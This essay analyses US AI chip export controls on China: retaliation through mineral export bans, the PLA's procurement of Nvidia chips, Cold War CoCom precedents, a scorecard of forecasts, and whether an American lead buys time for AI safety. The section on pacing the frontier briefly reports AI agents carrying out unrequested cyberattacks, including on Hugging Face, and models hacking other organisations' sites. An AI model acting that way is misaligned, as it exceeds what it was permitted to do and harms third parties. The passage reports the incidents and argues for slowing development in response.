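China could restrict mineral exports long before the United States restricted AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Beijing's control over mining and processing to small steps by every leader since Deng Xiaoping. China cut off rare-earth exports to Japan during a maritime dispute in 2010, according to The New York Times' *China’s Rare Earth Restrictions Aim to Beat U.S. at Its Own Game*. The Commerce Ministry began drafting a general export control law in 2017. The law, which took effect in December 2020, allows China to take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm it.

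Beijing did not have to use these tools. When China's export control system was still new, CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* warned that wider American controls could lead Beijing to use it more actively. The December 2024 ban fits that warning closely, since it came one day after the HBM rule and covered materials for chips. Beijing is unlikely to have chosen that week for some other reason.

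China's April 2025 controls on rare earths came two days after the US tariffs and would probably have happened without any chip controls. The October 2025 controls had several causes, including the expansion of the US Entity List and US port fees. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University also told The New York Times that Chinese officials wanted to show their strength before Trump met Xi. The US chip controls probably affected when Beijing acted and how it wrote its rules more than whether it would ever use rare earths against the United States.

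### After the remote-access rule

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced the rule, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. A week later the same ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which was about to run out. Beijing could have retaliated at once by letting the suspension lapse.

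Beijing extended the suspension by only two months, though, to 27 January 2027. Both this suspension and the one on rare earths will expire before mid-February, when data centres that already serve Chinese customers must have licences. Beijing can wait to see how many licences Washington grants. It is also negotiating a longer trade deal, which retaliation could wreck.

Beijing may also have shown restraint because the rule helps Chinese chipmakers. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua expected that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to domestic chips. Another Chinese analyst, Xiang Ligang, conceded that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". This admission, notable in a state-run newspaper, makes it less likely that Beijing stayed calm because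 it thought the rule was harmless.

### How to count the costs

Retaliation should count against the chip controls only to the extent that the controls made it more likely or more severe. As an invented example, suppose a rare-earth cutoff would cost the United States $50 billion, and the chip controls raised the chance of one from 30% to 40%. The controls' share of the expected cost would be 10% of $50 billion, or $5 billion. Blaming them for the whole $50 billion would make them look ten times as costly. If the controls also added three months to the American lead in AI, each month would have to be worth about $1.7 billion to offset the $5 billion.

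An estimate of the harm from China's retaliation should avoid counting the same harm twice. If Washington allows sales of H20 chips to China to keep magnets coming, the estimate should include the extra computing power China gets, but not the damage from the shortage that the sales prevented. For the November 2025 deal, it should include the loss of the rule on subsidiaries and whatever harm China's controls had done before the suspension. Nvidia's sales lost to Beijing's import restrictions are already part of the cost to American companies, so they shouldn't be counted again under retaliation.

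The dispute also harms other countries. European and Japanese manufacturers needed licences for Chinese rare earths too, although the chip rules were American. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Washington's policy changes have made it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their own industries. This matters to the United States because its equipment controls need these governments' help.

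New mines and refineries outside China will cost money too, but only part of that cost is attributable to the chip controls, because they would also protect the United States in disputes over tariffs or Taiwan. Until they open, Washington may decide against issuing some controls for fear of losing access to rare earths, and trade statistics won't show that effect.

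## Whether the controls keep AI chips from China's military

The costs of Chinese retaliation would be easier to justify if the controls kept advanced chips from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as officials first intended. The controls have made it harder for the PLA to buy American AI chips, but it still requests them by name and seems to have some. It also needs so few that no realistic ban could stop it from getting enough. The controls probably affect the PLA more by holding back the commercial developers whose models it uses than by denying it chips directly.

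### What the procurement records show

PLA units advertise many unclassified purchases online so that private companies can bid for them. Researchers can read these notices and the announcements of who won, but neither proves that the goods arrived.

The broadest count of chip requests comes from *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, which collects data on Chinese companies. WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025 and found that more than 540 named a particular AI chip.

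| Nvidia chip | US controls announced | Records naming it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 177 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 70 |
| H100 | October 2022 | 58 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 17 |

In some cases suppliers agreed to deliver these chips on the military's terms, but no record documents the final delivery, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The records therefore support a weaker claim than WireScreen's, which describes the PLA as "acquiring" the chips. The totals also include requests made before the controls, among them the 70 for the A800.

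The largest contract WireScreen found was worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million). The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded it for a cluster of 474 computers. At the $35,000 per H100 assumed earlier, that money would have bought about 1,570 H100s, enough to repeat DeepSeek V3's main training run in ten weeks. The real cluster was probably much weaker, since it cost about $116,000 per computer, which is less than the price of eight H100s alone.

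Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting. None was for a major weapons system. The PLA's biggest AI projects may be classified, so these requests are a better guide to the variety of its interests than to how much it spends.

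In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of notices requesting advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. McFaul and Bresnick say such notices can't show how many American chips the PLA uses.

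Universities may be another route. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the nonprofit research group C4ADS, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and January 2026. It found that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. But such ties don't mean that the chips went to military work, and one of the report's examples was a tender that nobody had yet won.

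Patent applications are better evidence that military researchers have the chips, because applicants describe equipment they have used. In October 2025 Reuters identified 35 patent applications from the previous two years that mentioned using A100s. They came from NUDT and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with a history of defence research. The same institutions filed 15 applications that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the A100s had reached China before the controls. Nvidia replied that recycling small quantities of old chips "doesn't enable anything new".

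### How military buyers adapted

Failed purchases are the clearest sign that the controls had some effect. After 2022, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which does research for the PLA's cyber force, could not complete some of its tenders for American chips and had to reissue them in another form. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt.

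Some units lowered their technical requirements. Others bought through shell companies, or asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands so that the purchase looked domestic. The PLA's logistics force avoided buying chips by awarding a 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) contract to Paratera, a Chinese company that rents out computing time. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. At $2 per chip-hour, the contract would rent about 160 chips around the clock for a year.

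The PLA has also turned to Huawei. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analysed several hundred tenders from 2025 and told Reuters that the military was increasingly using contractors that claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Beijing was pressing its whole economy to buy Chinese technology at the time, so the controls may not have been the main reason for the shift. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

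### DeepSeek, Zhipu and the PLA

American officials have accused DeepSeek of helping the PLA but have published little evidence that it does so knowingly. An official told Reuters (2025) in June that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the PLA and its suppliers, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the records. The State Department later said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations.

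Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA notices over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The number of notices is limited evidence of DeepSeek's own involvement, because anyone can download its models. Most of the contracts went to other private companies, which can build such tools without DeepSeek's help. The House Select Committee on China (2026) cited this study in its January letter to the Commerce Secretary about DeepSeek's military role, so the letter is not independent evidence of that role.

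The letter's new evidence came from company documents, which showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support, treating it, in the committee's words, "as a legitimate commercial partner". The PLA later adopted DeepSeek's models. An American company can therefore help the Chinese military indirectly, without selling it anything or knowing that it will benefit.

IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes further procurement records that two House committees published in November 2026. One notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network on which soldiers practise attacks and defence. Another project, from May, required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on a military network with no internet connection. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

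An annex to their report says that people associated with the First Bureau of the PLA's cyber force had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, several times, most recently in August. The committees understand that this bureau works on electronic spying and cyber espionage. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have come to plan joint work, see a product demonstration or carry out a security inspection.

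The public evidence that the PLA wants Chinese commercial models is strong, but the evidence that their developers cooperate with the PLA is much weaker. Whether they cooperate matters more for deciding whether to punish a company than for judging chip controls, because the PLA can use a published model without the developer's approval.

### How much compute military AI needs

Many military systems need very little computing power. Suppose a drone's software takes 100 billion operations to find objects in one image and handles 30 images a second. It would need 3 trillion operations a second, or about 0.3% of an H100's rated speed. Cheung and Lau report that PLA researchers want to run AI on Kirin processors, which Huawei makes for phones. Software that schedules supplies or finds ships in satellite pictures may need a larger computer, but not a frontier data centre. Chip controls can't keep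 this much computing power from any large country.

Language models need more hardware, but still not much. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V3 takes up 671 gigabytes of memory, and 16 H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes. The laboratory that asked for 16 H100s planned to use two much smaller models, so its request was easily large enough. An Nvidia spokesman, John Rizzo, dismissed the PLA's requests, saying that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. That figure reasonably describes the clusters that train and serve the leading models, but a military unit can run a trained model on a tiny fraction of that number.

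Planning can also take little compute. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. If the model wrote 500 tokens about each scenario, it would need to produce about 104,000 tokens a second. That would take at least 26 H100s at the rate used earlier for V3, 4,000 tokens a second per H100.

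Intelligence and cyber work could use far more compute. An agency using a model of V3's size to read a billion messages a day, at 500 tokens each, would need about 1,450 H100s. Running 10,000 hacking agents that each used 10 million tokens a day would take about 2,400 more, by the earlier estimate for long documents. Both tasks together would use about 0.2% of the compute inside China in the spring of 2026. One percent of the chips that smugglers are thought to have brought in by the end of 2025 would be more than enough for both.

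Rizzo is therefore probably right that China has enough domestic chips for its military. But military units would be unlikely to bother with shell companies if Huawei's chips suited every job equally well. Nvidia's mature software may matter more to them than speed, especially for programs that engineers wrote for Nvidia chips years ago.

McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models, and that the PLA then adopts them. If a chip shortage delays Moonshot's next model by six months, the PLA also gets it six months later, however many chips it has of its own. The delay could matter a good deal in cyber operations, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed at attacks that the best American models could carry out. It would matter much less for translating documents or recognising ships, which older models already do well.

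The PLA can also download American models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA's intelligence tools very likely use models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. Any delay the controls cause in Chinese models therefore hinders the PLA only on tasks for which no published model, from any country, is good enough.

### Controls on a country or on named users

BIS controls AI chip sales to all of China on the grounds that sellers can't reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones, and Nvidia's sales network there supports that reasoning. The Wire China found that at least 23 of the 120 or so Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won contracts since 2022 from military-linked buyers, including universities on the Entity List and subsidiaries of defence contractors. The contracts averaged about $250,000, and the records don't show that all of them involved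 Nvidia products. The same companies also sell to civilian customers, so a ban on only military sales would depend on resellers to identify the final user.

Universities are harder still to classify. All of the Seven Sons are on the Entity List, and in 2019 about a quarter of the employed graduates of three of them worked for defence contractors. A graduate of one, Beihang University, told The Wire China that military work was only a small part of the university's activity, and compared it to American universities where Lockheed Martin recruits. A university can send many graduates to defence contractors and still do mostly civilian work, and a shared laboratory may use the same server for military and civilian work in the same week.

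Washington already restricts sales to named users, but NUDT and the Jiangnan Institute kept seeking American chips for years after it listed them. If the rest of China could buy freely, a listed institute would need only a cooperative reseller. Under a country-wide ban, the reseller must first find a smuggled chip, which costs more and can fail, as some of the Jiangnan Institute's tenders did.

The H200 licences test whether officials can screen individual buyers. The Wire China notes that licences reportedly went to a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, whose major investors include a missile manufacturer, and to Maginfra, a new company with an address in the same office complex as a subsidiary of the server maker Inspur. The US put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting military modernisation. These connections do not show that either buyer would pass chips to the PLA, but officials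 would have to investigate such connections for every applicant. Small leaks would also matter. If 1% of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong ended up with the military, it would gain 6,000 chips, almost four times as many as NUDT could have bought with its $55 million at the prices assumed above.

Supporters of narrower controls can reply that the PLA needs so few chips that neither approach can stop it from getting them. A ban on sales to Alibaba and every other civilian company would then cost a great deal and still leave the military with enough chips. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, accepts that the controls have caused delays and forced Chinese companies to use worse technology, but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success". Castro's organisation, ITIF, has long argued that lost American sales strengthen Huawei. If so, the PLA contractors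 that use Huawei's chips would eventually get better hardware too.

Whether a country-wide ban is better than a list of barred military buyers depends partly on which military uses are most dangerous. If they are drones and targeting systems, a ban adds little to a well-enforced list, because neither can keep out the few chips these systems need. If they are cyberattacks that require the strongest models, a list of military buyers would not cover the civilian laboratories that train those models. Adding the laboratories to the list would be enough only if the controls also stopped them from getting compute through other companies. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released a model that the House Homeland Security Committee, citing a US government assessment, describes as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks.

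## What Cold War embargoes and early forecasts tell us

The chip controls are only four years old, so both sides of the debate look for lessons in the Western embargo on technology exports to the Soviet Union. The Soviets fell far behind in computing, but probably more because of their planned economy and their decision to copy American machines than because of the embargo. Forecasts made since 2022 are a more direct test. Some badly underestimated Chinese models, and neither supporters nor critics of the controls have a clearly better record.

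### How CoCom worked

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It met in Paris and kept lists of nuclear, military and dual-use goods that members should not sell to communist countries. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) explains that CoCom was not based on a treaty. It kept its lists secret, needed every member's consent for a new restriction, and had about a dozen permanent staff. Each government enforced the rules under its own laws and could ignore them without breaking any legal obligation.

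Members could also ask for exceptions, and by the 1970s CoCom was handling thousands of requests a year. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), by Michael Mastanduno and Jennifer Lind, describes one exception that let an American company sell the Soviets grinding machines for precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. It also describes how allies asked for more exceptions as Washington did. The H200 licences could lead allies to do the same, since Washington is asking the Dutch to give up sales of machines while it lets Nvidia sell chips.

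Historians disagree about how much CoCom achieved. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". The Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, so the embargo failed if its purpose was to prevent that.

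### Why Soviet computers fell behind

In the late 1950s, Soviet computer science was a serious rival to the West's. But factories built many incompatible machines, so users couldn't share programs. Planners decided to replace them with one family of computers, called Ryad, modelled on IBM's System/360. According to Holland (1974, *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*), a senior Soviet scientist leaked the plan around 1964, though the official history dates the decision to December 1969. Copying IBM seemed safe because the design had already succeeded and came with a large stock of software.

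The results were poor. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reports that a Soviet planning official had hinted at production of 12,000 to 15,000 machines in the five years to 1975. The Soviet Union and its allies built about 1,700, mostly the smaller models and typically with about a quarter of the planned memory. Factories lacked good integrated circuits, and the military took the best ones. East Germany made the most reliable copy, but its prototype took scientists and engineers at least 7,000 person-years.

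Copying also made it harder to catch up. Soviet engineers had to wait for IBM to release a computer, work out how it was built, and then make it with worse components. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) put the Soviet lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s. It forecast that Soviet computers of the late 1980s would be comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, a lag of roughly 15 years.

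Soviet planning made this worse because managers had to meet production quotas, and stopping a line to install new technology put the quota at risk. Managers were also reluctant to adapt the foreign equipment they did receive. Lind and Mastanduno report that managers at one chemical plant made the British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and making three turns counterclockwise.

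Levin, Hsu and Cho conclude in a 2023 paper from Stanford's Hoover History Lab, *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, that such internal failures were the main cause of the Soviet lag. They note that Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, but the gap did not close in between. This is weak evidence, because the relaxation never covered the best machines. *Time* reported that in the 1970s Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million Cyber 76, which the Soviets said they wanted for weather forecasting.

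Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, gives the controls a larger role in the Soviet lag in computing. In 1967 the United States began to allow licences for simple computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Within months, the Soviet government moved resources from its own computer research to foreign licences and hardware. Cappiello argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together then widened the gap. If so, the Soviet case supports Jensen Huang's argument for keeping rivals dependent on American technology at least as well as it supports denying them that technology, since access helped lead the Soviet Union to stop developing its own. Beijing seems determined to avoid the same mistake, judging by how few H200s it has let in.

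Estimates differ on how far the Soviets trailed the United States in technology in the 1980s. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) found that the Soviets were 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and might be falling further back, particularly in computer science. The Pentagon wanted stricter controls, which gave it a reason to stress the losses. But both estimates could be right, since copying a chip is easier than building a reliable computer and writing software for it.

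### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

CoCom's best-known failure began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four machines for milling ship propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that the machines cost $17.4 million, stood two storeys high and could control nine axes of movement at once. CoCom's limit was two, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled the machines and made a similar false claim to its own government. In 1983, Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines, disguised as drilling equipment, for another $10.7 million.

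All the 1983 machines were running in Leningrad by late 1984. American officials first confronted Japan in 1986, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, and Japan did not admit the violation until mid-1987. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Congress passed its own sanctions in 1988. Toshiba Machine had at first refused to sell to the Soviets, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were already selling them similar equipment.

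The smoother propellers reportedly made Soviet submarines much quieter. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the real figure. The CIA officer recalls that Pentagon officials used the affair to argue for more submarines, while some in Congress used it to attack Japan over trade.

Eight machines could do this much damage because they could keep making propellers for years. The National Academies called such tools "keystone equipment" and reported a widespread view that controls should concentrate on them. The same argument supports restricting chipmaking machines before chips. But a chip factory needs hundreds of machines, regular servicing and spare parts, so a single illegal sale would help SMIC much less than one helped the Leningrad shipyard.

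### What earlier controls cost American companies

The National Academies also commissioned Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, which put the American economy's losses from export controls at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Only $1.4 billion of the $9.3 billion was lost exports to communist countries. Another $5.9 billion was lost exports to other Western countries, where customers could avoid American paperwork by buying from someone else.

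*Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who oversaw the controls, denounced the study. Finan's total adds lost profits to lost sales, which already include some of those profits, so it counts some losses twice. But it leaves out long-term damage to relations with customers. The lost exports alone came to $7.3 billion, or about 2% of all American exports that year.

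This suggests that Nvidia's lost sales in China could be a poor guide to the full cost of the chip controls. American exporters might eventually lose more from the licences they now need for Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil, if customers there find other suppliers. But Finan found that the losses were concentrated in less advanced products, which foreign companies could also make. Customers for the best AI chips have few alternatives, which helps explain why Nvidia has grown so fast despite the controls.

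Critics of the chip controls often cite satellites, because customers found other suppliers after the US restricted exports. American companies had launched satellites on Chinese rockets, and Washington feared that China was learning from them. According to the US Department of Commerce, the government moved commercial communications satellites to the US Munitions List in March 1999, so exporters had to follow the rules for weapons, known as ITAR. The French company Alcatel then announced an "ITAR-free" satellite. According to The Space Review, Alcatel's market share grew from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, while the American share fell from 83% to 50%. A market downturn contributed to the American decline, but the magazine attributed most of an estimated $2.5 billion to $6 billion in lost sales to the controls.

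China improved its rockets anyway, as CEPA's *H200* points out. The US Departments of Defense and State (2012) concluded that communications satellites without classified parts were not critical to national security and did not belong on the list.

European companies could build a good satellite without American parts, but nobody can yet build an AI chip as good as Nvidia's without American technology. The satellite case is a better warning about chipmaking equipment than about chips, because Washington claims authority over foreign machines that contain American components. That gives ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to design their machines without them.

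### What carries over to China

Some of CoCom's problems have already returned with the chip controls. CoCom's members set out to restrict a short list of military technologies, but the US government kept pushing to extend the list and in the 1980s wanted it to cover ordinary personal computers. The Biden administration likewise promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and then widened the controls almost every year. Chinese buyers use front companies and third countries much as the Soviets did, and American allies again complain that the US government decides for them.

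Trade is the biggest difference between the Cold War embargoes and today's chip controls. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, and the Soviet bloc bought less than 1% of American exports in 1985. Lind and Mastanduno note that China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. An embargo therefore costs these countries more, and China can retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* calls the old controls a success but says that Soviet isolation made them much easier to run. China's home market also gives Huawei far more customers than Soviet computer makers had.

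The allies were also more united during the Cold War. Soviet troops were stationed in the middle of Germany, while the Netherlands faces no direct threat from China. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, so the Soviets had less chance to stockpile goods from one member before it matched another's restrictions, a chance Chinese companies have had repeatedly.

China is also much better at using foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. Levin and colleagues thought in 2023 that China shared some Soviet weaknesses, such as poor links between universities and companies, and that these might protect the American lead better than export controls. That looks doubtful after DeepSeek and Kimi K3. The controls can still matter, because a country that uses chips well loses more with each one it can't get. Denying the Soviet Union a little more technology made little difference if it wasted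 much of what it got.

Finally, AI is advancing much faster than mainframe computers did. If chips doubled in power every two years, a seven-year lag in the 1970s meant machines about 11 times weaker. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a 14-month lag leaves a country equally far behind. A short lag in AI can therefore matter as much as a long one did in the Cold War, and a loophole that stays open for a year does far more harm than it would have then.

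### How forecasts since 2022 have turned out

The table shows scores for eleven claims from all sides of the debate. One comes from *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), in which Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that regulating American AI would not let China take the lead. Two come from Gregory Allen of CSIS and Geoffrey Gertz, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, both of whom Lind and Mastanduno quote. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against giving up safety rules to win a race with China. Most of the other forecasters appear in earlier sections.

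| Who and when | Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, May 2023 | If China can't buy American chips, it will build its own. | Half right. Chinese companies may supply half of China's AI chips in 2026, but Huawei's output is about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | Chinese researchers believed their language models were at least two or three years behind. | Wrong. The lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and never exceeded 14. |
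| Patel, Ahmad and Xie, SemiAnalysis, September 2023 | The controls are clearly failing. | Half right. Nvidia's A800 and H800 did get around them, but the firm later judged that the controls had limited Chinese chip production. |
| Gertz, before Trump's second term | Trump would use Biden's controls "at full force". | Half right. He restricted remote access, but also allowed H200 sales and suspended the rule on subsidiaries. |
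| Christophe Fouquet, ASML, December 2024 | The ban on extreme ultraviolet machines will leave China 10 to 15 years behind. | Too early to say. China reportedly has a prototype but no machine fit for a factory. |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything will need millions of chips and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Only well-enforced controls can stop China from getting that many. | The date is open until the end of 2027. China has millions of AI chips, but most are much weaker than Nvidia's best. |
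| ITIF, spring 2025 | Companies shut out of China will have less to spend on research. | Wrong so far for Nvidia, whose research spending rose by over 40% in the year its Chinese sales fell. |
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, June 2025 | Huawei can make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. | Wrong as a guide to supply. Huawei shipped about 800,000, though many contained foreign parts. |
| Allen, quoted in 2025 | Chinese buyers never stop finding legal loopholes, while Washington manages one update a year. | Largely right. The A800 stayed legal for a year, and renting chips abroad stayed legal until November 2026. |
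| Abiri, 2025 | Advantages in AI disappear within months. | Half right. Chinese developers match most American models within months, but by then there are better American ones. |
| Brookings, February 2026 | AI progress has levelled off. | Wrong. Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared two months later. |

Unlike many forecasts, these claims are specific enough to check, so the proportion that were wrong is weak evidence about forecasters in general, and the kinds of error are more informative.

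People underrated Chinese models. Toner and her co-authors took their figures from Chinese researchers, who could be expected to know, and some American experts gave similar figures around the same time. These figures made little allowance for distillation, published research and chips that Chinese companies could still buy or rent. Toner and her co-authors' broader argument has held up better, since China has still not taken the lead.

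Kessler's figure for Chinese chip production was too low by a factor of four, so the record doesn't show that people generally overestimated it. His figure may have been closer to what China could make by itself, because dies from TSMC could have supplied nearly all the chips Huawei shipped that year. The critics mistakenly treated China's ability to make AI chips as evidence that it could soon make enough of them. Huang was right that China would build its own chips, but Chinese developers still don't have enough.

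Commentators on both sides also read too much into single events. News reports called the first Trump administration's restrictions a "lethal blow" to Huawei, but the company recovered. When DeepSeek released R1, The Economist wrote that it had "laid waste to several years of American policy", although DeepSeek had trained it on American chips that were legal when it got them.

Allen's claim, the only clear success in the table, was mainly about how slowly Washington works. Governments have been hard to predict in other ways too. None of the eleven claims covered the possibility that Washington would license the H200 and Beijing would then keep most of the chips out of China.

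Forecasts for 2030 deserve similar caution. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. If that forecast is off by as much as Kessler's was, in either direction, the real figure could be anywhere from 3 million to 72 million.

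## Export controls and the choice between racing and cooperating with China

Tighter export controls have not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI safety, though the talks have produced little so far. Some supporters of the controls worry less about which country wins than about whether anyone will be able to control very powerful AI. They want the American lead to give developers time for safety work, but the lead is too short to give as much time as they want. Some critics reply that the controls make a reckless race more likely, and others say that no lead could make such a race safe. Another group would use the controls to get a treaty.

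### Whether a lead would buy time for safety

Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained the idea to ChinaTalk in February 2025. He agreed that China would jump ahead if American developers simply slowed down. But he said export controls could give those developers a lead, and they could use part of it to work on safety. With a two-year lead, they might spend six months making sure that their systems were safe. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

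By September 2026, Amodei wanted the slowdown to begin. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

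Amodei did not offer to relax the export controls in return. His essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause and supported coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei also argued that the American lead was already large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

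The US lead is big enough for small precautions but not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In his 2025 example, he would have spent a quarter of the lead on safety. A quarter of the current lead of four to eight months is one to two months. If the controls account for about three months of the lead, they have added about three weeks for safety. Even if the lead grew to the 12 to 24 months that supporters of denying China chips expect, American developers would have to use up all of it to get the time Amodei wants.

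American laboratories may have more room to slow down than this suggests. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, so it could slow to 53% of its current speed and still keep pace. But a laboratory that much faster should be pulling steadily ahead, and the measured gap hasn't grown that way, probably because Chinese developers copy American models and methods. *America First* suggests that if foreign developers depend heavily on public American models, American companies could slow their releases together and keep their lead. The author calls this speculation, and nobody has measured how strong the dependence is.

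A lead over China does not ease competition between American companies, and Anthropic's closest rival is OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Fortune (2026) reported a similar view among experts, that no company can credibly slow down alone because less cautious rivals would gain ground.

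There is some evidence of caution, but the resulting delays have lasted weeks rather than months. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of new models after some of their models hacked other organisations' sites, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. The US government also kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks.

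Anthropic has since promised to try a 14-day "waiting period", during which it won't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates how much delay such measures would cause.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
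|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, as Amodei proposes for legislation | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland's model also implies that postponing one large training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

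The two-month delay from the longer waiting period would be shorter than the current US lead, but Washington might not accept it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If officials reason this way with a lead of several months, they might do the same with a lead of a year.

### Whether the controls fuel the race

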